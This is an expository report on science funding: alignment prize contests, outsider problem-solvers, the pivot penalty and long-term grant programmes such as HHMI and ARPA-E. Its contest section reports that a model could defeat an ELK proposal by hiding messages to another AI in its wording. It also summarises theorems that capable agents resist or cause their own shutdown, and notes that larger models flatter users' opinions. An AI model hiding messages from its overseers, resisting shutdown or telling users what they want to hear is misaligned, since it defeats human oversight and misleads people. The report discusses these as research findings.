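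The Alignment Research Center's ELK contest drew 197 proposals. According to *ELK prize results*, the organisers awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000, but nobody won the $50,000 prize.

The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, and several contained tricks or counterexamples it had not seen before. But most explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and the proposals resembled each other more than it had expected. In its list of the main ideas and the people behind them, 16 of the 29 credits are for one idea, rewarding the reporter for being useful to a second AI system. The reporter could defeat this by hiding messages to the second system in its choice of words. All the entrants started from the same technical report and examples, which may have steered them towards the same ideas.

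The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledged that its judging involved many "fuzzy judgment calls", that it applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and that it had probably made mistakes. It also warned that the lack of a prize was not a reliable sign of a proposal's value. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that Holden Karnofsky would have won $15,000 if he had not been on ARC's board.

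None of the proposals solved the problem. The Alignment Research Center's next major step was a paper on the "presumption of independence", which it described as an open problem central to its approach to latent knowledge. The paper is about how to make a sensible estimate by treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. This idea was not among the contest's main types of proposal.

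Besides seeking a solution, ARC wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. The $274,000 could have been well spent as recruitment if it drew even a few capable people into the field permanently.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Language models generally improve with size and training computation. The Inverse Scaling Prize (2022–23) was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Such tasks might reveal flaws in training methods that would get worse as models grew.

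This question could be tested. According to *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), each entrant submitted at least 300 examples with correct answers, results from a series of public models, and an argument for the task's importance. The organisers then ran the examples on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that entrants could not pick tasks to suit the quirks of one series. They also paid people to answer a sample of the questions. Without that check, a true-or-false quiz with the answers switched would have looked like inverse scaling.

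The two rounds attracted 99 entries, including revised ones. The organisers awarded 11 third prizes, nominally worth $5,000 each, but no second prizes ($20,000) or grand prize ($100,000), because no task met their criteria. They therefore spent only about $55,000 of a $250,000 pool. One winner appears in the paper only as "The Floating Droid", which suggests credentials counted for little.

In one winning task, the model had to write a phrase that began like a famous quotation but ended differently. Larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending. Another winning task added the word "not" to ordinary quiz questions, and larger models tended to overlook it.

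Most of these trends did not continue in a larger model. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tried the 11 tasks on a Google model trained with about five times as much computation as any in the contest. Performance still declined steadily on only four. On six, it fell and then rose as models grew, and on one it rose throughout. The researchers suggest that many of the tasks contain an easier "distractor" task. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized ones do the distractor instead, and the largest can ignore it. Adding one worked example to the prompt ended the steady decline on the remaining four tasks as well.

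Even after performance recovered, the largest model still did no better than the smallest on many of the tasks. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) still finds inverse scaling in 115 of 1,485 ordinary benchmark questions, or about 8%, across openly available models with up to 405 billion parameters. However, these are single questions scattered through standard tests, not whole types of task. The contest's organisers conclude from the reversals that trends in small models are an unreliable guide to large ones.

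### The AI Alignment Awards

A third contest had hardly any test for success. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* offered up to $100,000 to anyone who could make progress on either of two problems. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The shutdown problem is how to design a useful system that neither resists being switched off nor tries to bring it about. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, gave $75,000 towards the shutdown contest.

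The organisers received 118 entries and awarded seven main prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, totalling $61,000, according to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*. The largest went to Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, for work on the shutdown problem. He proved two theorems showing, roughly, that under certain assumptions a more useful agent will try to prevent or cause its own shutdown in more situations. Any solution must therefore break one of the assumptions, and Thornley went through them to find the best one to break.

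He chose completeness, the assumption that an agent can always rank two options or is exactly indifferent between them. People often violate it. Someone who cannot decide between two careers will usually still be undecided if one pays a dollar more. Thornley proposed training agents to lack a preference in this way between any two courses of events that differ in when shutdown happens, so they have no reason to hasten or delay it. He acknowledged the training method was speculative.

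Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for a related proof. He showed that an agent indifferent to shutdown cannot meet both of two seemingly desirable conditions, because together they would give it circular preferences.

The judges had to apply their criteria loosely when awarding the prizes for goal misgeneralisation. The top prize, also $11,000, went to Thane Ruthenis, who had been among the winners of ARC's contest. One of the judges, John Wentworth, wrote that the proposal was not particularly promising, as Ruthenis recognised, but showed an unusually strong grasp of part of the problem. Rewarding that grasp is reasonable if the aim is to find talented people, but it is not the same as rewarding a solution.

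Another prize went to work by three researchers and Ethan Perez, who had helped organise the contest's predecessor, the Inverse Scaling Prize. The four used language models to write 154 sets of test questions, and with these they found new cases of inverse scaling. For example, larger models were more likely to repeat a user's own opinions back to them. The three researchers shared $6,000, and Perez took no money.

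Enthusiasm for such contests can also fade. An earlier AI Alignment Prize, which ran from 2017 to 2019, received 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in its four rounds, according to the online forum LessWrong. The prize's organisers blamed a lack of prestige and the demands on their own time.

### Outsiders and checkable answers

| Contest | How the organisers judged an answer | Entries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
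| InnoCentive, 2001–05 | Written criteria, often with experimental proof | About 1,640 | 49 of 166 problems solved |
| Latent knowledge, 2022 | Whether they needed a new counterexample to defeat it | 197 | 32 prizes, problem unsolved |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022–23 | Results on private models, plus a judgement of importance | 99 | 11 third prizes, nothing higher |
| AI Alignment Awards, 2022–23 | The opinions of expert judges | 118 | Seven main prizes, problems unsolved |

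The published results of the alignment contests don't compare entrants by how far their training was from the problem, so it is unknown whether distance helped. InnoCentive's contests suggest that an outsider's advantage depends on a clear problem and a way to check the answer. The crystallographer could tell from a short statement that her methods applied, and the firm could tell that her answer was right. Someone from another field will find it harder to see that their methods apply if the problem is vague, and harder to convince the judges if they have no test.

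The lack of a test does the most harm when good answers are rare. Suppose a contest draws 200 entries, of which two are good. A reliable test will pick out those two. Judges relying on their own opinion might recognise a good entry 80% of the time and mistake a bad one for good 10% of the time. On average they would approve 1.6 good entries and about 20 bad ones, so about one winner in 13 would deserve the prize.

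Such mistakes probably affect insiders and outsiders differently. In the grant competition that Boudreau and colleagues studied, evaluators gave lower scores to the most novel proposals. But if an unfamiliar chemical works in the laboratory, the judges' doubts about it no longer matter.

Partial tests help, but each one used in the alignment contests left something important to opinion. ARC could show that a proposal failed by finding a counterexample, but if it found none, the proposal might have been good or ARC might have lacked imagination. The Inverse Scaling Prize's organizers could confirm that performance fell with size in the models they tested, but not that the decline was important or would continue. For most of the winning tasks, the decline soon turned out not to continue in a larger model.

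Thornley's entry is the closest in these contests to the crystallographer's. He used a tool from another field, the theory of rational choice, to prove results that the judges could check, even though there was no test for a solution to the whole problem. The proofs don't establish whether real AI systems will satisfy their assumptions or can be trained to. Still, the case suggests that outsiders can do well on a poorly specified problem if they find a well-specified piece of it. It is only one case, and nobody knows how many other entrants brought in tools from other fields and made no progress.

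The alignment contests may have produced no breakthrough because their problems were harder than InnoCentive's, rather than because they lacked tests for solutions. ARC's contest also lasted only weeks, and about 70% of InnoCentive's problems went unsolved despite clear criteria. Organizers of a future contest could learn more at almost no cost by asking entrants, as Jeppesen and Lakhani did, how far the problem was from their own field, hiding entrants' names from the judges, and checking several years later which ideas other researchers had taken up.

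A funder who wants answers from outsiders should put much of its effort into the problem statement. InnoCentive's staff and the firms' scientists worked out in advance what would count as success, which made it possible to judge strangers fairly. Where nobody can yet write such a statement, someone first has to work out what the problem is. Contests pay poorly for that work, and a grant to an individual may suit it better.

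## Scientists who move into an unfamiliar field

People who entered InnoCentive's contests usually thought they already had an answer. A funder who pays a scientist to change fields can't count on that, and needs to know how scientists generally do in unfamiliar fields. The best evidence seems contradictory. Papers do worse the further their authors have moved from their earlier work, but papers that scientists publish for a distant discipline do unusually well, and newcomers produce highly cited work in fields that have lost a leading figure.

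### Measuring a move

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, analysed 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million American patents. They call a move away from one's earlier work a "pivot". An earlier version, *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (2024), sets out the formula. It compares the journals a new paper cites with those the author's papers cited over the previous three years:

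pivot = 1 − cosine similarity of the two lists of journal counts

Suppose a scientist's recent papers cited a physics journal 8 times, a chemistry journal 4 times and a biology journal once. The scientist's new paper cites the physics journal once, the chemistry journal 4 times and the biology journal 8 times.

1. Multiply the two counts for each journal and add the results: (8 × 1) + (4 × 4) + (1 × 8) = 32.
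2. Find the length of each list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. Both are √(64 + 16 + 1) = 9.
3. Divide the first result by the product of the lengths to get the cosine similarity: 32 / (9 × 9) ≈ 0.40.
4. Subtract from 1: the pivot is about 0.60.

A paper that cites the same journals in the same proportions as before has a pivot of 0, and one that cites none of the old journals has a pivot of 1. For patents, the researchers used the technology codes of the cited patents instead of journals.

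The scientist in the example seems to have gone from physics to biology, but their pivot of 0.60 was also the median for ordinary papers in 2020. Scientists can change their reading a lot without leaving their field. When Hill and colleagues replaced the 40,225 journals with 154 broad fields, only 5% of papers had a pivot above 0.5. Much of the movement they measured was therefore within fields, and true outsiders were a small part of it.

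### The penalty

Hill and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was in the top 5% by citations for its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. For patents, the rate fell from 8.0% to 3.8%.

Some of this gap could arise because weaker scientists pivot more, so the researchers compared papers by the same person. A scientist's lowest-pivot work was 2.1 percentage points more likely to be a hit than the rest of their work, and their highest-pivot work was 1.8 points less likely. This 3.9-point difference is about three-quarters of the raw 5.2-point gap, so most of the penalty isn't due to who pivots.

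The penalty has grown steadily over five decades. It appears in 93% of the 154 fields and has become steeper in 88% of them. It also appears in measures that do not depend on other scientists' citations. Patents were 43% less likely to cite the highest-pivot papers than the lowest-pivot ones, and the stock market valued the highest-pivot patents 29% lower.

Scientists choose when to pivot, and some may do so because their old work has stalled. Hill and colleagues therefore studied outside events that pushed or pulled people into new work: retractions of published papers, and a 2015 project that tried to repeat 100 psychology studies and failed with 64. Affected researchers made unusually large pivots afterwards, and the penalty remained.

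COVID-19 was a much larger shock, and the median pivot for 2020 papers on the disease was 0.82. Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* reports that the team compared 83,000 of these papers with 2.63 million others from that year. The COVID-19 papers had more impact than average, but the further their authors had moved, the less impact they had. Interest in the pandemic could make up for some of the penalty. A scientist who moves to a neglected problem will not have that help, because few people work on it and could cite the results.

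### Reputation, risk or expertise

Being unknown in the new field seems to explain at most part of the penalty. If newcomers did good work that was overlooked for this reason, the penalty should mostly disappear among papers with different pivots that the same scientist published in the same journal at about the same time. Hill and colleagues found that the penalty was only about 28% less steep among such papers. It was also nearly as strong among young scientists, who have less of a reputation to leave behind.

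Large pivots seem to do worse on average without having a better chance of an extreme success, unlike the exploratory projects in the earlier best-of-ten example. High-pivot papers had fewer citations across the whole distribution, and they were even scarcer in the top 1% and the top 0.1% than in the top 5%. Higher risk therefore doesn't explain the low average. That explanation would have mattered most to a funder of breakthroughs, who could accept more failures in exchange for an occasional spectacular success.

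A lack of expertise fits the evidence better. High-pivot papers cited more unusual pairs of sources than other papers did, but fewer conventional pairs. They seem to lack the conventional core that Uzzi et al. found in the most successful papers, probably because scientists who pivot haven't yet learned what everyone in the new field knows. The growth of the penalty also fits this explanation, since there is more to learn than there was in 1970. But the explanation is inferred from reference lists, and nobody tested the scientists' knowledge.

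### What citations may miss

The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research, organised one evaluation of the 2024 version (Kao and Reinstein, 2025, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*). The unnamed evaluator praised the data and the breadth of the findings. However, the evaluator thought the researchers had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough and had used journals instead of fields, and that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals want might explain the result (The Unjournal, 2025, abstract of *Evaluation 1*).

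Hill and colleagues answer some of this fairly well. The penalty remained when they used fields and when they counted citations over different periods.

The concern about benefits is harder to dismiss, because citations to a single paper may understate the benefits of a move. When a scientist changes fields permanently, the penalty falls on their first few papers. After three years in the new field, their papers count as small pivots, so any later success counts in favor of staying put. The physicist Leo Szilard's later papers in biology would have counted this way. Hill and colleagues also compared papers with everything the author had published before, and still found a penalty. That reduces the problem, but doesn't show whether people who move are better or worse off ten years later. Dashun Wang, one of the team's leaders, told Physics World that changing direction carried a penalty "at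 least initially".

Citations also don't measure all of a paper's benefit to other people. If a virologist's tenth-best paper is the only one on a dangerous new virus, it may be worth more than the other nine. Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields* summarises an editorial in *Nature* that took a similar view and called for incentives for scientists to explore new fields.

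The study also leaves out anyone with fewer than five publications or patents. This matters for funders of independent researchers because some applicants may have no research record, such as a programmer or philosopher who takes up a scientific problem.

### Surprising papers and "expeditions"

*Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023) reached a much more favourable conclusion about outsiders. Shi and Evans built a model that predicts which subjects and sources will appear together in next year's papers, and called a paper surprising if the model gave its combination a low probability. *The Innovation Recognition Paradox* (2026), which uses the same model, calls such combinations "weird".

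The model gives each journal a share in each of many hidden categories, which roughly correspond to scientific fields. It learns the shares from earlier papers, and each journal's shares add up to 1. Then

surprise = −log (sum over categories of the product of the journals' shares)

In an example with only two categories, medicine and computing, journals A and B are each 90% medicine and 10% computing, while journal C is 10% medicine and 90% computing. For a paper that cites A and B, the sum is (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82, and the surprise, using natural logarithms, is 0.2. For a paper that cites A and C, the sum is (0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.18, and the surprise is 1.7. The model also uses each journal's popularity to predict which combinations will appear.

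Shi and Evans calculated surprise separately for a paper's keywords, which they call its contents, and for the journals it cites, which they call its contexts. The two scores are almost unrelated. A 1997 paper on a program for searching protein and DNA databases was in the 97th percentile for surprising contexts, because it drew on both computing and biology, but only in the 15th for contents. It became one of the 15 most cited papers of all time.

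That paper fits the general pattern. Among about 10 million biomedical papers published up to 2000, those with the most surprising contexts were four times as likely as a random paper to be among the 10% most cited for their year. Those with the most surprising contents were twice as likely. Nearly half of the papers that were most surprising in both ways reached the top 10%.

Shi and Evans wanted to find out where such papers come from, so they measured how varied each author's career was, how varied the team's combined background was, and how far the new paper's journal was from the journals the authors had published in before. They call a long distance between journals an "expedition". Papers by authors with varied careers and by varied teams were somewhat more likely to be hits, but expeditions were the best predictor. Papers from the longest expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a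 random paper to be hits. The pattern was even stronger in physics, but expeditions made no significant difference among patents.

These are correlations among published papers, as Shi and Evans acknowledge. An outsider's bad idea is likely to be rejected, and then it never counts as a failed expedition. Their definition of distance may also be a problem, because a general journal such as *Nature* belongs partly to many fields and so probably looks distant from every specialist journal. A chemist who publishes there could appear to be on an expedition, and would also get more citations because of the journal. The main comparison uses raw hit rates, with no adjustment for the journal's prestige.

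It also ranks papers against all others of the same year, whatever their field, although some fields cite much more than others. This can affect the results a lot. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* (Larivière, Haustein and Börner, 2015) describes an earlier study of Dutch physics in which interdisciplinary programmes had lower impact than core ones by raw citations, but the gap narrowed when the researchers used relative measures. Hill and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing papers within fields.

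### When a star scientist dies

Both studies look at people who chose to enter a field and managed to publish there, so they can't show how many others stayed away. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied this question using the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who were still active in research. The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die.

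The researchers defined a subfield around each paper from a star's last five years on which the star was the last-named author, which in the life sciences means the head of the laboratory. Each subfield consisted of that paper and the articles the PubMed database lists as related to it, based on its words and subject terms. The dead stars had 3,076 subfields.

For comparison, the researchers looked for papers in the same journal and year whose last author was a star who was still alive. The two papers had to have similar numbers of authors and citations, and the two stars had to be within five years of each other in age. For example, they matched a 1998 *Science* paper on yeast by Ira Herskowitz, one of the stars who had died, with a paper on hepatitis C from Alan Perelson's laboratory. The matching produced 31,142 comparison subfields. The researchers then measured how the number of papers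 changed after a death, relative to the change in the matched subfields. The two groups had followed similar trends until then, which makes it plausible that the deaths caused the later differences.

After a star scientist died, the star's former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Within five years, the increase had made up for the decline. The increase was small, at roughly one extra paper every three years in an average subfield.

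The extra papers were unusually good, at least by citations:

| Citation rank of paper | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | +38% |
| Next 4% | +26% |
| Next 20% | +13% |
| Bottom 75% | No clear change |

If non-collaborators' papers otherwise had an ordinary spread of citations, these figures imply that about a third of the net increase was in the top 5%.

Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield, not from the star's established rivals. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on other literature. The number of papers that cited nothing from the subfield increased by 14%, while the number that cited any of it did not increase.

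The outsiders Azoulay and colleagues identified were established biomedical scientists who changed topic, and few came from another discipline. The subfields averaged only about 77 papers when the star scientist died, so an outsider to Herskowitz's subfield could have been another yeast geneticist. The researchers could also identify only authors who were on the faculty of an American medical school or had NIH funding.

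### What keeps newcomers out

Newcomers probably stayed away because they expected to lose an argument with a famous expert, or to have little to add while that person was at work. Subfields grew about 13% after the death of a more cited star and 4% after the death of a less cited one. The stars do not seem to have kept people out by controlling money or journals, since only three of the 452 sat on NIH review committees in the five years before their deaths, and another three edited journals.

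The star's co-authors may also have affected how much newcomers' work grew. In the subfields of the most eminent stars, it grew by 14% where few of the star's co-authors had sat on NIH committees, but did not grow where more had. It also grew more in subfields whose papers were less alike, and in those where authors less often worked in closed circles. These comparisons are much weaker evidence than the main result, because they don't rest on random variation and many of the differences are not statistically significant.

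The results also don't show that science gained overall. The newcomers published no more in total than before, so their work in the star's subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues note that a dominant figure may help a young field by getting everyone to build on the same assumptions, and they decline to draw policy conclusions. The useful finding for a funder is that capable people sometimes stay out of a field for reasons unrelated to the quality of their ideas.

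### Reconciling the findings

The two studies disagree about extreme successes as well as average results. Hill and colleagues found the largest shortage of high-pivot papers among the most successful papers, while Shi and Evans found that surprising papers had their greatest advantage there. The data therefore do not support reconciling the studies by supposing that changing fields lowers average results but raises the chance of an extreme success. Slow recognition of novel work could hide some successes, but the penalty for changing fields held over several citation periods.

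Individuals who move may do badly while teams that combine fields do well. Uzzi et al. found that teams were 37.7% more likely than single authors to add novel combinations to familiar knowledge, and a colleague from the new field could supply the conventional knowledge that newcomers lack. But Hill and colleagues report that the penalty for moving persists among collaborative papers, and in Shi and Evans' data a team's variety predicted hits less well than how far it had moved between fields. Wang sensibly recommends pairing newcomers with established researchers in the new field, but neither study shows that this removes the penalty.

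A better explanation is that the two studies measured different kinds of distance. A pivot is a change in what a scientist reads and cites, while an expedition is a change in where the scientist publishes. A physicist who applies methods from physics to a biological problem, cites mostly physics journals and publishes in a biology journal has made a long expedition but a small pivot. A physicist who drops physics and tries to work as a biologist has made a large pivot. The first physicist has an advantage over biologists, but the second has to compete with them on their own subject.

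Two findings support this account. Most of the pivot penalty remains when the journal is the same, so the penalty seems to come mainly from unfamiliar sources rather than an unfamiliar audience. And the newcomers who did well after a star's death relied on literature from outside the subfield, though Azoulay and colleagues did not check whether they already knew it. InnoCentive's crystallographer, who solved a toxicology problem with her usual methods, is another example. Still, the explanation remains a conjecture until someone calculates both distances for the same papers.

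The difference between closed and open fields is more speculative. Newcomers may do well after a star scientist's death because outsiders already had good ideas that the field had not tried, whereas in an open field people would already have tried the obvious ideas from other fields. Hill and colleagues did not sort fields by how hard they are to enter, so their results can't confirm this. But they found a penalty in nearly every broad field, which suggests that openness alone does not make large pivots succeed.

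The difference between scientists who bring a method with them and those who start again is probably the most useful part of this evidence for programmes that recruit from other disciplines. A funder can ask applicants which of their existing methods they will use, why people in the field have not used them, and who will tell them what is already known. An applicant who mainly offers an outside perspective is more like the scientists who made large pivots, and would need a grant long enough to learn the field.

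## Long grants and high-risk programmes: HHMI, NIH, ARPA-E and Grand Challenges Explorations

Scientists who need years to learn a new field, or to find out whether an odd idea works, will struggle if they must show results by the next grant renewal. Several American funders have responded by giving longer grants, attaching fewer conditions or changing who decides what to fund. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), the best-known test of whether this helps, compared life scientists who worked under two very different sets of rules.

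### A project grant and an appointment

The standard NIH grant, known as the R01, pays for a project that the applicant has described in detail. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, instead appoints scientists as "investigators". They stay at their universities, but HHMI pays their salaries and part of their research costs, and lets them change direction when they like. Azoulay and colleagues describe the two sets of terms roughly as follows:

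| | NIH project grant | HHMI appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Three years | Five years |
| What it pays for | A particular project | The scientist's research in general |
| First renewal | As strict as any other | Lenient |
| If the funder refuses renewal | The money stops | Two more years of support |
| Feedback | Some, at renewal | From eminent scientists |

Scientists who will lose their laboratory if a three-year project fails have good reason to choose one that will probably work. If they expect a lenient first review, they can try something doubtful and drop it if it goes badly. Azoulay and colleagues checked whether HHMI's first review was really lenient, and found that it depended much less on performance than the second. Anderson (2013) reports in *Evaluation of the NIH Director's Pioneer Award Program* that about 80% of investigators win renewal after five years, and that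 they stay for 15 years on average.

The difference in length is smaller today, with a typical NIH grant running for five years and an HHMI term for seven. The three-year NIH figure comes from pooling grants made between 1960 and 2002. According to the blog Nintil, which has published the most detailed critique of the study, fewer than 10% of NIH project grants now last three years or less.

### What the HHMI investigators produced

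Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and compared them with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. This was a demanding comparison group, but the HHMI scientists still had better records before their appointment, with 1.3 times as many publications and 2.3 times as many in the top 1% by citations.

To reduce this imbalance, the researchers estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from facts such as career age, gender, NIH funding and the number of highly cited papers from the scientist's own laboratory. They then gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled HHMI appointees. In the standard version of this method, a member of the comparison group with an estimated chance p gets

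weight = p / (1 − p)

A prizewinner with a 50% chance therefore counts as one person, and one with a 10% chance as about a ninth of a person. The researchers applied this weighting when they compared how each group's output changed after the appointment date.

By their preferred estimates, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's total publications by 39% and publications in the top 1% by citations by 96%. It also led to 35% more "flops", meaning articles that were cited less, adjusting for age, than any of the scientist's work from before the appointment.

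Azoulay and colleagues regard the flops as important evidence, because a programme that only picked brilliant people should not make them fail more often. But flops rose by about as much as total output, so the share of papers that flopped hardly changed, as would happen if scientists simply published more of the same kind of work. The hits are harder to explain this way, because if output rose by 39% and papers in the top 1% by 96%, the share of papers in the top 1% rose by about 40% (1.96 / 1.39 ≈ 1.41). The figures therefore suggest better work on average more than a wider spread of results.

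The researchers also looked for signs of exploration. After their appointment, HHMI investigators changed the subject keywords on their papers more than the prizewinners did, and a wider range of journals cited their work. Their keywords were also newer, but Nintil notes that the difference was about 0.027 years, or ten days, and was not statistically significant in the more robust analysis. The investigators seem to have moved to nearby topics rather than distant fields.

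### Did the appointment cause the difference?

Universities could each nominate a few candidates to become HHMI investigators. A panel then looked for people with an independent research programme and a "big hit" published without their mentor, and interviewed candidates in the later stages. The variables in Azoulay and colleagues' model explained only about 16% of the variation in who was appointed. Some of the rest was surely luck, but some was probably information that the panel had and the researchers lacked.

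Nintil compares the problem to picking fund managers. Among 100 managers with excellent results over the past five years, some are skilled and some were lucky. Their records look alike, but over the next five years the lucky ones will fall back towards the average. If HHMI's panel could recognise the skilled scientists, the matched prizewinners would include more of the lucky ones, and HHMI would appear to have caused a difference that already existed. The prizewinners' output of top papers did fall after the date of comparison, as this explanation predicts. The most successful prizewinner had 38 papers in the top 1% by the end of the study, against 144 for the most successful HHMI investigator, even though there were five times as many prizewinners.

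The size of the estimated effect also depends on the method. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that the method behind the 96% figure is more vulnerable to trends that began before the appointment. Their alternative, a simpler comparison of changes over time, gives 43%, which would still be a large benefit if the appointment caused it.

HHMI's panel might also have picked people who were about to branch out anyway. Azoulay and colleagues reply that the two groups had worked on equally novel topics before the appointment, and that similar people sat on the panels for the early-career prizes. They accept that this doesn't settle the matter. A panel that interviews candidates can learn about plans that don't appear in the candidates' papers.

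Even if the appointment did cause the improvement, the reason may have been money or prestige rather than freedom. Anderson puts HHMI's support in 2005 at about $600,000 a year in direct costs, plus salary and equipment, and investigators could also hold NIH grants. They also gained prestige, which attracts talented students. HHMI laboratories trained about five times as many future winners of early-career prizes as the comparison laboratories. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that adventurous young researchers sought out the HHMI laboratories. If so, some of HHMI's gain was a loss to other laboratories, and the benefit would shrink if every funder copied the model.

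The study is evidence about giving freedom to proven insiders, not outsiders, although advocates of unconventional funding often cite it. HHMI required a record of success in the life sciences, which a programmer with an idea about proteins or a physicist on a first biological project would not have had.

### The NIH Director's Pioneer Award

The NIH started the Pioneer Award in 2004, in response to complaints that its reviewers were too conservative. The award is open to scientists at any stage of their careers. According to Anderson, who headed the NIH division responsible for it, applicants submit a five-page essay and three letters of reference, with no budget and no need for preliminary data, and a panel interviews the finalists. Winners receive $500,000 a year for five years and must spend at least 51% of their research effort on the project.

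Unlike HHMI, the NIH requires winners to do research that departs substantially from anything they or anyone else has done before. Panels took this seriously, and marked down one "outstanding" candidate whose proposal was too close to their current work. Established scientists who win the award must therefore change direction in a way that, in Hill and colleagues' data, usually lowers the impact of their papers.

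The NIH hired the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, to evaluate the 35 awards it made from 2004 to 2006, which cost $87.5 million in total. The evaluators used four comparison groups because none was adequate alone. In the table, the rows on random sets of grants and on finalists come from Nintil's reading of the full evaluation, and the other rows come from Anderson.

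| Comparison group | What it held roughly equal | How the Pioneers did |
|---|---|---|
| 35 similar scientists with NIH project grants | Field, career stage, institution | More papers per grant, the same number per dollar, higher ratings from experts |
| 30 random sets of 64 to 100 project grants | Total cost | Fewer citations in total than most sets, but more for their most cited papers |
| 39 HHMI investigators appointed in 2005 | Prestige | Fewer papers and citations per person, about the same per dollar, similar expert ratings |
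| Finalists who did not win | Interest in the award | Better results, from a slightly better starting point |

The expert ratings are the most favourable evidence for the award. The evaluators recruited 94 experts, who conducted more than 1,500 reviews of the scientists' most important papers, up to five per scientist. The evaluators removed the funding acknowledgements from the papers. The experts rated the Pioneers' papers clearly higher for innovation and impact than those of similar scientists with ordinary grants.

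But the ordinary grants were worth only about half as much in total, and a larger grant produces more papers from which to choose the best five. Suppose one grant produces 10 papers and another produces 20, with quality normally distributed around the same average. The best five of the 20 will, on average, be about half a standard deviation better than the best five of the 10. Some of the Pioneers' advantage must come from this. Citation counts don't have this problem. By that measure, the Pioneers had a longer tail of highly cited papers, but the overall difference in citations per paper was not statistically significant.

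The comparison with random sets of grants is the most useful one for a funder with a fixed budget, and its result depends on the funder's aim. A funder who wants the most citations in total would apparently do better with many ordinary grants. A funder who cares only about the most cited papers might prefer the Pioneers, but the similar scientists on ordinary grants also beat the random sets on that measure, so the choice of scientist may have mattered more than the type of grant.

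Anderson concluded that the NIH should continue the award, but acknowledged that the differences might come from the amount of money or the people. The rejected finalists offer the best check on this, because they had applied for the same award and nearly won it. Their papers looked much like those of the matched scientists on ordinary grants. But they had slightly fewer citations than the winners before the award, so the panel seems to have distinguished somewhat between the two groups.

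An earlier evaluation, which Nintil also describes, examined whether the award paid for research that would not otherwise have happened. Of the unsuccessful applicants, 80% pursued their idea at least partly, including 24% who pursued it in full, with other grants or none. The evaluators interviewed 21 winners, of whom seven had changed their plans and six thought their project had failed. A failure rate of nearly 30% suggests the Pioneers took real risks, although ordinary grantees did not answer the same question.

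The award's record is compatible with the idea that scientists can change direction successfully if they have five years and a generous budget, but nobody measured how far the Pioneers moved from their earlier research. Most of them, like the HHMI investigators, worked at leading research institutions.

### ARPA-E and the judgement of programme directors

HHMI and the NIH both relied on panels. The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which funds early-stage energy technology for the American government, gives more power to individual programme directors. They choose projects with the help of outside reviewers but don't have to follow the reviewers' scores.

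Before anyone applies, a single ARPA-E director "decides what problem to solve and why", ExecutiveGov reports, and has to defend the idea at several points. The agency's head calls this the focused model. About every three years, the agency also holds an open call for projects that fit no existing programme, through which it has found areas it "had no idea existed". Outside experts score and comment on the proposals, and applicants can respond to the comments before the agency decides. The National Academies, which reviewed ARPA-E for the government, found that the agency judges how much each project would contribute to its goals if it succeeded, and does not strictly follow the ranking by score.

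This approach lets directors judge the size of a project's possible benefit separately from its likelihood. They can also consider the reasons for individual scores, which an average hides. If three reviewers give one proposal 4, 4 and 4 out of 5, and another 5, 5 and 1, the first has the higher average, 4.0 against 3.7. But a director who reads the comments may find that the third reviewer scored the second proposal low only because they doubted a material would survive high temperatures. If a cheap experiment could settle that, the second proposal might be the better choice.

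Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, used ARPA-E's internal records to compare the projects that directors chose with those that ordinary peer review would have chosen. The directors tended to fund proposals on which experts disagreed more. They also appeared to prefer proposals that reviewers had described as "creative". Goldstein and Kearney found that the directors' projects did not perform significantly worse in the short term.

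This is encouraging, since reviewers elsewhere tend to penalise the most novel proposals. It also fits tentative evidence in Li and Agha's data that NIH staff found some good projects when they overruled reviewers. But avoiding worse short-term results is a modest achievement. If ARPA-E's reviewers are as poor as the NIH's at ranking strong proposals, directors could depart from the ranking with little effect on results even if their own judgement were no better than chance. To show that the directors' judgement improves results, a study would have to compare their choices with a random selection from the same proposals.

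ARPA-E exists to produce technology that transforms how people make and use energy. Short-term measures can't show whether it has succeeded, because a new kind of battery, for example, may take 20 years to reach the market. The records also can't show how the rejected proposals would have done with ARPA-E's money.

A small circle of researchers produced most of this evidence. Goldstein and Kearney began their analysis as consultants to the National Academies review. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) disclose in *Funding Breakthrough Research* that all four of them took part in the review, two as committee members. Pierre Azoulay, who led the HHMI study, was a committee member and also supervised the Kearney thesis in which the ARPA-E analysis first appeared. Replication by a separate team would be valuable, though these ties are no reason to doubt the results.

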